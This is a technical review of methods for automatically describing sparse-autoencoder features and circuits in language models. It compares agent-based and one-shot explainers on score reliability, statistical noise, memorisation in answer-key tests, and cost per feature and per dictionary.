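A first pass has nine steps. The first four are for writing and testing input hypotheses, the next three for amplifying the feature and describing the result, and the last two for writing and judging the functional interpretation. If a score is too low, the agent repairs the part that failed and keeps the rest. For example, if too few texts activate the feature, the agent narrows the input hypothesis and writes new texts. If near misses activate the feature, the agent adds exclusions. If the Output score is low, the agent can revise the hypothesis, look at more tokens or change the prompts in which it amplifies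 the feature.

The loop runs for up to ten rounds, and DAFI returns the best complete set of three hypotheses from any round. In one case, the first pass failed all three tests because it mixed the meaning "added" with words about supplements. Five rounds later, the input hypothesis covered "added", "append" and "bolt on" but excluded "extra", and the Input score was 1.00.

DAFI usually starts from Neuronpedia's activating examples, but it can also search for its own. It inserts nearly all of the model's roughly 256,000 vocabulary tokens, one at a time, into a short template and records which ones activate the feature. For one feature in layer 18, no token did so alone. The agent then put "Despite" before each of 50,000 random tokens, and four activated the feature. Repeating this with the whole vocabulary found 39 such tokens, including "soundness" and "flawless". No fixed set of single-token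 tests would have revealed this pattern, but the agent ran such follow-up searches for only 5 of 100 features.

Refinement reduced the effect of the starting evidence but did not eliminate it. The Input score rose from 72.7% to 88.5% for descriptions that began with single-token searches, and from 82.1% to 91.4% for those that began with Neuronpedia's examples.

### How much refinement added

The main comparison used features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B. SAGE, a method from Han and colleagues, tests competing hypotheses on new sentences. It describes only what activates a feature, so Liu and colleagues compared it with DAFI on the Input score.

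| Method | Features | Texts that activate (A) | Near misses that don't (B) | Input score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 84.6% | 72.8% | 78.3% |
| DAFI, first pass | 100 | 83.8% | 80.4% | 82.1% |
| DAFI, after refinement | 100 | 91.6% | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Code, with a budget | 25 | 84.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude Code, no budget | 25 | 97.6% | 90.7% | 94.0% |

DAFI scored 13.1 points higher than SAGE. Its first pass accounted for 3.8 of those points, and refinement added the other 9.3. The first pass was no better than SAGE at naming what activates a feature, and its whole advantage came from near misses. SAGE writes negative controls but isn't optimized for this score, whereas DAFI's prompts call for explicit exclusions from the start.

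DAFI's first pass already uses several model calls, tests its input hypotheses on the network, and apparently keeps the best of them, so the 9.3-point gain does not measure the difference between an agent and a single call. A true one-shot description might score lower than this first pass. The gain also came from a minority of features. Across a larger set of 250 features, the lower of A and B improved for 35% and stayed the same for 64%.

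A more serious limitation, which InterpAgent shares, is that DAFI uses the same score to guide the repairs, choose which round to return and report the final result. The test also seems to be small. The share of features that passed was 80% with thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8, and 50% with a threshold of 0.9. This pattern would be expected if there were usually five texts of each kind, because A and B would then be multiples of 0.2.

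With five texts, a description can pass by luck. Suppose that the true values of A and B are both 0.75, which is too low to pass. The probability of getting at least four out of five on both is about 0.40. If the agent tested the same description on new texts in each of three rounds, the probability of passing at least once would be

1 − (1 − 0.40)³ ≈ 0.78

DAFI entered an average of 2.9 rounds per feature. Its repairs are often real improvements, as in the "added" example, but the published scores can't distinguish these from rounds that scored higher by chance.

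DAFI also had the advantage over SAGE of saving successful repairs as written "skills" and reusing them on later features. After it collected skills from 120 features, the share of 50 held-out features passing all three tests rose from 58% to 92%. The 100 features in the main comparison came from a pool that included both the held-out features and those DAFI had used to build its skills. Liu and colleagues name DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model that wrote and judged the explanations, but don't say whether SAGE also ran on it.

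On 100 features of a different model, Qwen3 1.7B, DAFI's final Input score was 75.3% without skills from Gemma and 80.5% with them. The improvement suggests that experience transfers between models, but both scores are below 91.4%, which may not be typical.

### A general coding agent with the same pipeline

Liu and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They gave it DAFI's nine-step pipeline, the thresholds for passing and up to ten rounds, but no list of repairs. It had to read the results, work out what had gone wrong and decide which settings to change.

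Without a budget, Claude Code reached 94.0% on Input, and 19 of the 25 features passed all three tests. Its lead over DAFI on Input is too small to mean much with so few features, but a general agent with the same pipeline and feedback described activating inputs about as well as the specialised system, although it used far more tokens. DAFI's repair rules therefore don't seem necessary for a high Input score. They may matter more for the Output score, which was 54.8% for Claude Code and 66.7% for DAFI.

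The 84.0% that Claude Code scored with a token budget is weak evidence of how well it can refine a description, because most of its runs probably ended after the first round, which it shares with DAFI. It always completed that round, but couldn't start another once it had used as many tokens as DAFI had used on that feature, and its average usage was about four times DAFI's. The scores were also close to those from DAFI's first pass on 250 features, which had an Input score of 83.3%, an Output score of 32.5% and a pass rate of 8%. Claude Code's budgeted runs had an Output score of 35.0%, and two of the 25 features (8%) passed all three tests.

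### Output scores against TokenChange

On the same 100 features, DAFI's output descriptions scored 66.7% and TokenChange's scored 27.8%. TokenChange did worst in layer 0, at 10.8%, and best in layer 24, at 46.1%. DAFI's scores varied much less, from 61.7% to 73.3%.

Refinement accounts for nearly all of this lead. On the set of 250 features, DAFI averaged 32.5% before refinement, only slightly above TokenChange, and 69.5% after. This gain is much larger than the one on Input, which fits the idea that agents help most where the initial evidence is poor.

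But the comparison favours DAFI, because TokenChange amplifies a feature in random prompts, while the Output score measures the feature's effect in texts that already activate it. Liu and colleagues have a good reason to use activating texts, since they want to know what the feature does when it is normally active. Still, TokenChange's explainer received different tokens from those used to judge its description. A simple control would be to give a single model call the tokens that DAFI collected.

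DAFI can also change the prompts in which it amplifies a feature, and these prompts determine which tokens the description has to match. Suppose one prompt produces a mixed list of promoted tokens and another produces mostly place names. Switching to the second prompt would raise the score even if the agent understood the feature no better. Changing the prompt is sometimes justified, because an unsuitable prompt can hide a feature's effect, but some of the 37-point gain may come from finding a list that is easier to describe.

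A high Output score also doesn't mean the feature has a large effect. The score divides by the total increase, so a feature that barely changes the output can score as well as one that changes it completely. This probably explains why DAFI scored 63.7% in layer 0 even though Arad and colleagues found output scores near zero in early layers. Arad and colleagues' score uses the actual probability of the promoted tokens after the intervention.

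### How often the input and output differ

The input and output hypotheses both passed for 215 of the 250 features. Liu and colleagues used a language model to sort these features into three groups and reviewed its labels themselves.

| Relation | Share | Activates on | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 29.3% | construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Shift (related but different) | 63.7% | tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
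| Break (no clear connection) | 7.0% | "progress" | "whilst", "enquiry" |

The meanings were therefore not equivalent for 70.7% of the features. In the tourism example, a reader given only a description of the input would know when the feature is active, but not that it makes the model name particular destinations.

The exact percentage depends on where one draws the line between "equivalent" and "shift". A feature that activates on legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes" counts as a shift, although what activates it and what it promotes seem about as closely related as they are for the construction materials feature. Two people who labelled 40 features independently chose the same relation for only 70% of them.

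Gur-Arieh and colleagues had made a similar comparison by hand for 100 features of the same model, using descriptions that passed both of their tests. They judged the input and output descriptions similar for 41% of the features and found no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, the output description was either more general than the input description or added something to it. Both studies found that the two descriptions differ for more than half of the features but are unrelated for only a few. A description based on activating examples will therefore often describe what the feature does incompletely, but it will usually point to a related topic.

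The two people who labelled the relations also rated how plausible the functional interpretations were, without seeing DAFI's ratings. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with DAFI's, and they agreed with its pass or fail decisions on 95% and 92.5% of features. Both raters were authors of the paper, so people outside the project might agree less. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that judged the same evidence, agreed with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 87.1% of pass decisions for the Output score and 80.4% for the functional rating. These checks support the judge's decisions about individual hypotheses, but nobody compared DAFI's descriptions with SAGE's or TokenChange's by hand.

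### Choosing features for steering

If descriptions of the output are useful, they should help researchers choose which features to steer with. In AxBench, a steering benchmark, a judge model assesses whether the steered text contains the intended concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. SAE features had scored poorly on it. Arad and colleagues thought this was partly because the features were poorly chosen, so they discarded those with low output scores.

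On Gemma 2 9B, the strictest filter raised the average AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31, which are increases by factors of 1.9 and 1.2 over the unfiltered results. The paper's figure of a two- to threefold improvement is relative to the scores AxBench had published for SAEs. In AxBench's published results, asking the model for the concept in a prompt scored about 1.07.

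*From Input to Output* compared the output-score filter with one based on DAFI, using 500 pairs of concepts and features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. For the DAFI filter, a language model read DAFI's hypotheses and scores for each feature and judged whether the feature was suitable for steering. Liu and colleagues calculated the average steering score when keeping different fractions of the pairs. Across all fractions, the DAFI filter scored 30.5% higher than the output-score filter and 23.2% higher than no filter. The output-score filter therefore scored about 6% lower than no filter.

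Liu and colleagues do not treat this as refuting the earlier result. The two studies used different models, judges, instructions and rules for choosing the steering strength. The 23% improvement was also small in absolute terms, from 0.140 without filtering to about 0.17. The language model's judgement may have helped as much as DAFI's descriptions did, so a fairer test of the descriptions would give the same model one-shot descriptions of the features.

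*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also supports the point that a feature's score on one statistic is an unreliable guide to its usefulness. It examined the common practice of choosing the features whose activations correlate best with the desired behaviour. Across several steering methods and tasks, using only these features did not give the best results.

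## How far the tests themselves can be trusted

Many of the differences between explanation methods are 2 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. Delphi led the agent by about 2 points, SAGE improved prediction by 7, and refinement in NeuronScope added 5 to 10. Differences this small mean little if scores vary just as much when the method stays the same. Even a reliable difference may not show which description is more useful, and some low scores are due to the feature rather than its description.

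### Score changes without a change of method

To find out how stable the scores are, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M, a small open model, and Apertus-8B, a larger multilingual model from Switzerland, and aimed for about 250 features in each experiment. They varied four things:

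- *Corpus*: the Pile, general web text, Wikipedia or computer code.
- *Draw*: five random sets of 10 example passages, each taken from the 100 that activate the feature most.
- *Explainer*: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- *Wording*: the original description or one of three paraphrases.

They also compared three SAE designs, because researchers often use these scores to decide which design gives the most interpretable features. The table shows the percentage of variation each choice accounted for, first for Pythia and then for Apertus. Purity measures whether the passages with the highest activations are the ones that match the description.

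| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the four procedural choices together matter more than the SAE design, on every score and in both models. However, the shares they compare don't measure quite the same thing. On Pythia, changing the design moved the average simulation score by 15 points and changing the corpus moved it by 14, yet their shares in the table are 2% and 38%. The shares for the procedural choices apparently include changes in individual features' scores, which nobody can measure across designs because each design has its own features.

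Researchers usually compare explanation methods by how much their average scores differ. This table gives the gap between the highest and lowest average on Pythia, in points.

| What varied | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 3.3 | 3.9 | 13.8 |
| Draw | 1.8 | 0.9 | 64.6 |
| Explainer | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Wording | 1.1 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

If two papers report detection scores 2 or 3 points apart, the choice of corpus could explain the whole difference. A 10-point difference is larger than the effect of any one of these choices on Pythia, but papers usually differ in several ways at once. On Apertus, two of the experiments used the same SAE, corpus and explainer, but their average detection scores were 0.69 and 0.62. Each experiment sampled its own features, but with around 250 in each, chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the experiments probably differed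 in some other way too.

The 65-point range for simulation looks suspicious. The averages for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. If every feature had its own random draws, averages over more than 150 features would differ by only a few points, and there would be no reason for the two models' averages to follow the same pattern. Something common to all features probably caused the variation, such as a program that picked the same positions from every feature's ranked list. Under the published prompt, the scorer also gives one number per text, whereas SAGE's scorer predicts one per token. The instability may therefore not apply to other simulation scores.

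Scores for individual features can be much less stable than the averages. For one Pythia feature, the explainer described algebraic equations in nearly the same words after each of five draws. The simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. Comparing the descriptions would not have revealed this variation in the simulation score.

Detection is more stable, but this study's test is coarse. With 10 activating passages and 10 others, one changed answer moves a feature's score by 5 points. On average, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw shared fewer than one feature with the ten highest in another. A researcher would need a longer test to pick out the best-explained features.

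The choice of corpus can also change the description. The explainer described one Pythia feature as product and service descriptions when given examples from the Pile, as disclosures or directives when given examples from Wikipedia, and as comments in assembly code when given examples from GitHub. The detection scores were 0.65, 0.55 and 0.65, each measured on passages from the same corpus as the examples. Some features may behave differently in different kinds of text, so some of this variation may not be measurement error. But a good score on one corpus doesn't show that a description is accurate on others.

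### How large a difference has to be

The draw experiment gives a rough idea of how far apart two runs of the same one-shot method would be. On Pythia, detection scores had a standard deviation of about 0.055 across features, and only 18% of that variance was stable from one draw to the next. A feature's score therefore varied around its own average with a standard deviation of

0.055 × √(1 − 0.18) ≈ 0.050

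and the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 0.050 × √2, or about 0.07. Averaged over several features, 95% of such differences would fall within

- ±4.3 points with 10 features
- ±2.6 points with 27 features
- ±0.9 points with 250 features

Two runs of the same method could differ by as much as Delphi's 2.2-point lead over the agent on 27 features. They would be unlikely to differ by 10 points, even on only 10 features. Differences between runs may be larger in other studies, because detection scores in this experiment varied unusually little between features.

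Testing both methods on the same features and passages, with the same scorer, removes some of the noise, because an easy corpus or a lenient scorer raises both scores. Comparing scores from different papers doesn't remove this noise. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation with several draws and reporting how well the results agree. Researchers could rerun both the agent and the one-shot explainer and check whether the same one scores higher each time.

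The study itself was limited to one layer of each model and one scorer. It didn't include generation or intervention scores, so it provides little evidence about SAGE's 29-point gain on generation. The finding that fuzzing is unreliable may also be specific to this version of the test, because average fuzzing scores were only 0.51 to 0.57, where 0.50 is chance. If nearly every feature scores close to chance, there are few real differences for a repeated test to reproduce.

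Rewording a description had little effect on its detection score, which suggests that ordinary differences in style don't explain why human descriptions scored low in the 27-feature comparison. But language models wrote all the paraphrases, and people's descriptions may differ from automatic ones in ways that these paraphrases don't.

### What a high detection score means for a rare feature

Detection tests often use equal numbers of activating and inactive passages, but activating passages are rare in ordinary text. If a scorer given a certain description accepts 90% of activating passages and 10% of inactive ones, its balanced accuracy is ½(0.90 + 0.90) = 0.90, well above the medians that Paulo and colleagues found.

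If the feature activates on 1% of passages, then 10,000 passages include 100 that activate it and 9,900 that don't. The scorer accepts 90 of the activating passages and 990 of the others. The share of accepted passages that activate the feature is only

90 / (90 + 990) ≈ 0.08

Anyone who used the description to predict when the feature activates would be wrong about 11 of every 12 matching passages. The description would still be fairly good for interpreting an activation that has already happened, because it fits 90% of the activating passages.

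A rate of 1% is plausible for many features. In the Apertus SAE, 160 of 65,536 features are active on an average token, so the average feature activates on 0.24% of tokens. If a feature with that average rate activated randomly across tokens, about 7.5% of 32-token passages would contain an activation, and 42% of the accepted passages would be correct. But many features are much rarer than average. Van der Ben and colleagues had to sample 2,000 Apertus features to find about 250 that, anywhere in 10,000 passages, activated strongly enough to test.

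The following examples show how balanced accuracy and the reliability of a match can differ for a feature that activates on 1% of passages.

| Description | Activating passages accepted | Others accepted | Balanced accuracy | Accepted passages that activate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 8% |
| Broad, with better exclusions | 90% | 0.9% | 0.95 | 50% |
| Narrow | 60% | 0.1% | 0.80 | 86% |

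With better exclusions, balanced accuracy rises by only about 5 points, but a matching passage is six times as likely to activate the feature. The narrow description scores 10 points lower than the broad one, but a passage that matches it is about ten times as likely to activate the feature. Depending on how the researcher will use the description, a small difference in detection score can be important, and the description with a much higher score can be the less suitable one.

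Small tests can't measure these differences. A scorer that wrongly accepts 10% of inactive passages has a 35% chance of making no mistakes on a test with only 10 of them. With 100 inactive passages, as in Paulo and colleagues' test, it would make about 10 mistakes, compared with about one when using the description with better exclusions. Measuring an error rate of 0.1% would take thousands of passages. Human raters of image-neuron descriptions had a similar difficulty with rare concepts, and their labels were often wrong even when two raters agreed.

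Detection scores would be easier to interpret if researchers reported the two acceptance rates separately, along with how often the feature activates. Readers could then see the benefit of an agent's good exclusions, even if its balanced accuracy barely changed.

### Features that don't respond to similar texts

Tian and colleagues' sensitivity test can show when a low generation score is due to the feature, provided that the language model imitates the activating passages well. Each original passage has 10 tokens on either side of the one that activates the feature. GPT-4.1-mini writes all 10 new texts in a single call, because separate calls produced less variety. To check for copying, Tian and colleagues measured how often two texts shared a run of at least five tokens. This happened in 3.1% of pairs of a new text and an activating passage, compared with 3.7% of pairs of real activating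 passages, so the model was not simply repeating long stretches of the examples.

The main test used an SAE with about a million features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 2,061 features tested had high sensitivity, and some activated on all the new texts, but others activated on none. Sensitivity and interpretability were only weakly correlated (0.24), so a high score for a description doesn't guarantee that its feature will activate on similar texts.

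With only 10 texts per feature, some of the low results could be due to chance. A feature that activates on 80% of similar texts would activate on five or fewer out of 10 about 3% of the time. If all 1,347 features with good interpretability scores were like that, about 44 would have a measured sensitivity of 0.5 or less, roughly half of the 82 that did. Chance can't explain the 23 features that activated on two texts or fewer, because the probability of that result for such a feature is below 1 in 10,000.

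Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs became wider, across seven SAE variants. SAGE and the agent by Parkhamchuk and Payne both used SAEs with about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, so the problem is probably smaller in their comparisons than in the million-feature SAE.

Low sensitivity usually makes the difference between two methods look smaller. Suppose every sentence written from one description fits the feature's real pattern, but only half of those written from another do. If the feature activates on every text that fits its pattern, the generation scores are 1.00 and 0.50. If it activates on only half of those texts, the scores are 0.50 and 0.25, so the gap shrinks from 50 points to 25. Inconsistent features could therefore lower both of SAGE's generation averages, but they are unlikely to have created its lead.

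An agent may also be able to work around some of these failures. If a mathematics feature doesn't activate on algebra, an agent could discover this and write "mathematics, except algebra". The feature would then activate on most sentences written from the description. A one-shot explainer given only activating passages would have little reason to add the exception.

Researchers could separate the two causes of a low score by running both tests on the same features. A generation score of 0.40 with a sensitivity of 0.45 suggests a good description of an inconsistent feature, while the same score with a sensitivity of 0.95 suggests a bad description. Both tests would need the same threshold. Tian and colleagues count a text if the feature is active at all, but SAGE sets a much higher threshold, so a feature could pass their test and fail SAGE's.

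### Testing agents against published explanations

Another way to test an agent is to see whether it reaches the same conclusions as human researchers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) does this with circuits, groups of network components that together perform a task. Most of the components were attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a few were MLP blocks. For each circuit, researchers had already published the list of components, grouped them and described what each group does.

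| Task | Model | Components | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives something | GPT-2 small | 18 | 6 |
| Name the person who receives something | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 |
| Complete a year later than a given one | GPT-2 small | 12 | 2 |
| Complete an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 | 3 |
| Recall an object's colour | GPT-2 Medium | 27 | 3 |
| Recall which object is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 |

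The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, studied one component at a time. It could measure which tokens a head attends to, see which words the head's output promotes, and replace that output with the output from a different prompt. It averaged 14 tool calls per component. In a one-shot version of the system, the same model received a fixed set of results from the same kinds of experiment and wrote a description in a single call. GPT-5 then matched each description to one of the published ones.

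Both systems came fairly close to the published explanations, and the agent did about as well overall as the one-shot system. This comparison is unusually relevant because both systems received intervention results, so they differed mainly in whether the model could choose its own experiments.

However, the matching test can't measure much of what those choices might add. In one run, the agent studied a head that predicts "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It tried a similar sentence about a company and a client, and concluded that the head works only with people's names. That conclusion is more specific than the published description, but the extra detail doesn't raise the score because the judge only has to choose among six groups.

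Some matches are also easy to get without understanding the component. In the circuit for years, all eight attention heads belong to one group and all four MLP blocks to the other, so a system could group them correctly from the type of component alone. In the circuit for boxes, about 40 of the 64 heads are in one group, so a system that gave every head that group's description would be right for roughly 60% of them.

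### Memorised answers and doubtful references

The language model may also have answered from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the GPT-2 circuit for names without giving it any experimental results, it listed 16 of the 18 heads with their published roles, plus two incorrect entries. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of this circuit. For the task with boxes, Claude didn't recognise the published work but often guessed an explanation similar to the published one from a single example.

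Claude had apparently memorised most of the answers for the GPT-2 circuit, but this would have been easy to miss. Claude didn't mention recognising the circuit during its analysis, most of its descriptions didn't use the original paper's terms, and both systems still made mistakes on the circuit.

To find out how much the systems relied on memory, the team mixed the experimental results with randomly rearranged versions of the same results:

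(1 − α) × real result + α × rearranged result

Accuracy changed little at lower noise levels but dropped substantially for both systems when α was above 0.7. Noise should make little difference to descriptions that come only from memory, so memory alone can't explain the systems' performance. The stable results at lower levels are harder to interpret, because Claude may have used its memory or recognised the real pattern through the noise.

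The published explanations used as the answer key were not always reliable. Researchers had labelled one Pythia head as attending to the previous token, but in 150 passages from the Pile, the head attended most to that token only 42% of the time. The label may be more accurate for the original task than for general text. In the circuit with boxes, some heads in the largest group did not clearly behave as described when tested on 500 examples. An agent that described such a head correctly could lose points for disagreeing with the published explanation.

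### Swapping components instead of checking an answer key

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need a published answer. If two heads have the same function, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The team separately swaps the part that determines where a head attends (KQ) and the part that determines what information it passes on (OV). The distance between two heads is the average effect of these swaps,

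distance = ½(√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the next-token probabilities change. A good grouping puts heads that are close to each other in the same group. For each head, the silhouette score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other heads in its group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. Scores range from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

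| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than random grouping but mostly worse than the published groups. The agent did better on the two circuits for names and the one-shot system on the other three, so this test doesn't show a consistent advantage for either. It also checks only the grouping, so a system could group the heads correctly and still describe their function wrongly.

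### How much of this applies to single features

Memorisation is probably a much smaller problem for single features. An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, and most have no human explanation that a model could have learned. Neuronpedia publishes automatic descriptions, but a model would have to recognise a feature from its passages to recall its description. Most tests compare the description with measured activations, so repeating a published description would help only if it were accurate. Memorisation could matter more for a public benchmark with known answers, such as FIND, if newer models have trained on it.

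Guessing is a more realistic concern. If all the top passages are about law, "legal language" is an obvious guess. If that description is too broad, only a test with close negatives, such as legal passages that don't activate the feature, is likely to show it. Using human descriptions of features as the standard is also risky, because those descriptions may be wrong.

The swap test doesn't transfer directly to single features because it needs groups of components with similar functions. The closest equivalent is probably the ablation score that Bills and colleagues proposed. Unlike the swap test, that score evaluates the description itself.

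## What each explanation costs

Agents cost much more than single calls, though the difference in explanation quality is often too small to measure reliably. When Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran both methods on the same 26 features with the same model, the agent cost 34 times as much as a single call. The agent in the 27-feature comparison cost thousands of times as much as that single call.

| Method | Model | Date | Cost per feature | What the figure covers |
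|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | GPT-4o mini | 2026 | 727 tokens, $0.0002 | One call, no scoring |
| InterpAgent | GPT-4o mini | 2026 | 16,867 tokens, $0.0061 | 13 calls, four rounds of revision |
| Agent in the 27-feature comparison | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Late 2025 | $0.39 to $1.70 | A full run, in which the agent also scores its drafts |
| TokenChange | Not stated | 2026 | 4,840 tokens | Output description, no refinement |
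| SAGE | Not stated | 2026 | 796,000 tokens | Input description |
| DAFI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 758,000 tokens | Input, output and functional descriptions |
| Claude Code, with a budget | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 3.1 million tokens | The same three descriptions |
| Claude Code, no budget | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 13.3 million tokens | The same three descriptions |
| MAIA (image neurons) | GPT-4o | 2025 | $0.65 to $1.16 | Full runs, including repeats of failed ones |
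| History: one-shot | Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | $0.0009 | $1,300 for 1.5 million features |
| History: one-shot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | July 2024 | $0.0057 | $8,500 for 1.5 million features |
| History: earlier methods | Not stated | Before July 2024 | About $0.13 | About $200,000 for 1.5 million features |

The historical rows are EleutherAI's estimates of the cost of describing GPT-2's features. Models and prices have changed since then, but the estimates show that one-shot explanation was already cheap two years ago. Later one-shot methods such as AIR use even fewer tokens.

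### Why the ratios differ so much

Part of the difference comes from the number of rounds. InterpAgent's 13 calls would be consistent with one call for the first description and three in each of the four rounds, to write tests, criticise the description and revise it. DAFI's number of rounds varies by feature, and of 250 features, 145 took two or fewer and eight reached the limit of ten.

After DAFI had collected skills from 120 features, the average number of rounds it used on new features fell from 4.0 to 2.4. Skills from Gemma also reduced DAFI's token use on Qwen3 1.7B, from 434,000 per feature to 371,000.

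Re-reading often matters more than the number of rounds. In a long conversation, the model reads everything so far each time it takes a step. If every step adds k tokens, the total it reads over n steps is

k + 2k + 3k + … + nk = k × n(n + 1)/2

An agent that adds 2,000 tokens in each of 10 steps ends with a conversation of 20,000 tokens, but it processes 110,000 in total because each step processes the whole conversation so far. With 20 steps, the conversation is twice as long and the total is 420,000, almost four times as high.

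With no budget, Claude Code averaged 194 turns and 13.3 million tokens per feature, or about 68,500 tokens per turn. By the formula, a conversation that grew by 700 tokens per turn would reach that total with only 136,000 tokens of new text. The totals are so high because Liu and colleagues count the complete context for each agent. InterpAgent averaged only 1,300 tokens per call, so its calls probably include little of the earlier text.

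The bill may not rise as fast as the token count, because a server can reuse stored computation for text it has already processed. EleutherAI used this technique, called prefix caching, when it ran its own models. In its simulation test, about 24,000 of the nearly 26,000 prompt tokens were the same every time.

A few difficult features can also account for a large share of the total. When Claude Code ran without a budget, the median feature used 8.7 million tokens, well below the average, and one feature used 52.9 million, or 16% of the tokens for all 25 features. A researcher who estimated the total from a typical feature would therefore underestimate it.

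InterpAgent used 23 times as many tokens as the one-shot call but cost 34 times as much, because a larger share of its tokens were output tokens, which cost four times as much as input tokens in its price list. The measured costs imply that output made up nearly half of InterpAgent's tokens and about a fifth of the one-shot call's.

Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost far more per token than InterpAgent, at $4.90 to $6.50 per million tokens compared with $0.36. This range assumes that its cheapest run was its shortest and its most expensive run its longest. Claude Haiku 4.5, the model it used, is more expensive, which explains some of the gap. The token figures may also count the conversation only once, while the bill includes it each time the model reread it.

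Based on the price of GPT-5.4, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that InterpAgent would cost less than $0.13 per feature even with frontier models. This estimate is probably too low, because the same method gives $0.0019 for GPT-4o mini, less than a third of the $0.0061 they measured. If GPT-5.4 used as many tokens as GPT-4o mini did, InterpAgent would cost about $0.41 per feature, within the range for Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent. The choice of model can therefore affect cost as much as the design of the agent.

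InterpAgent's low price also comes from the model that gained least from revision. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando give no measured costs for Gemini or Claude.

### The cost of scoring

The one-shot figure of $0.0002 buys a description that nobody has checked. EleutherAI's price list from 2024 shows how much a check adds. With GPT-4o mini, a million descriptions cost $160 and a million scoring calls cost $125. Each scoring call covers only five passages, while EleutherAI's detection test used 70, so a full test takes 14 calls:

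14 × $125 = $1,750 per million features

Testing a description was therefore about 11 times as expensive as writing it. Adding a fuzzing test of the same size brings the total for writing and testing to about $0.0037 per feature. InterpAgent costs $0.0061, less than twice as much, but its final description would need the same independent tests. Its total would then be about $0.0096, or 2.6 times the cost of a tested one-shot description. That ratio is a better guide than 34 for anyone who intends to score every description.

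EleutherAI's total of $8,500 seems to leave out most of the cost of scoring. At its listed prices, writing the descriptions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost $5,100. The remaining $3,400 would not have paid for even one scoring call per feature, and a full detection test of all 1.5 million features would have cost about $53,000.

Simulation was even more expensive. EleutherAI listed it at $4,700 per million features with GPT-4o mini, about 38 times the price of detection. EleutherAI seems to have counted some of the prompt as output, which costs more than input. Counting it as input would reduce the price to about $3,900, about 31 times that of detection.

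InterpAgent's 13 calls may not include all of its scoring either. Four of its seven metrics need a language model, but test writing, criticism and revision already account for all 13 calls. If the metrics use additional calls, the total is higher than 13.

In a best-of-n comparison with equal spending, $0.0061 would pay for GPT-4o mini to write about 15 one-shot drafts and test each on 10 passages, or to write three drafts and test each more reliably on 70.

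Oikarinen and colleagues paid $0.72 to have people rate one description of one image neuron, about what it costs to have the agent MAIA write one. Each rating of an image cost $0.004. Their pilot test suggested that the resulting correlation would typically be off by 12% to 16% of its true value, depending on how they combined the ratings.

### The cost of a whole dictionary

A small cost per feature can become large for a whole dictionary, so the table multiplies the cost per feature by 16,384, the number of features in one of the smaller SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

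| Method | Cost per feature | Cost for 16,384 features |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot, GPT-4o mini | $0.0002 | About $3 |
| One-shot with detection and fuzzing tests, GPT-4o mini | $0.0037 | About $60 |
| InterpAgent, GPT-4o mini | $0.0061 | About $100 |
| InterpAgent, GPT-5.4 (estimate from measured tokens) | $0.41 | About $6,700 |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.39 to $1.70 | $6,400 to $27,900 |

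The last row shows what explaining the whole dictionary would cost if every feature cost as much as the cheapest run or the most expensive one. The true total would lie between these figures. Explaining one dictionary in each of the model's 26 layers this way would cost between $166,000 and $724,000. One-shot descriptions for all 26 would cost less than $100.

No prices are available for the DAFI comparison, so only the token totals can be scaled up. On one dictionary, DAFI would use about 12 billion tokens, Claude Code without a budget about 218 billion, and the one-shot calls 12 million.

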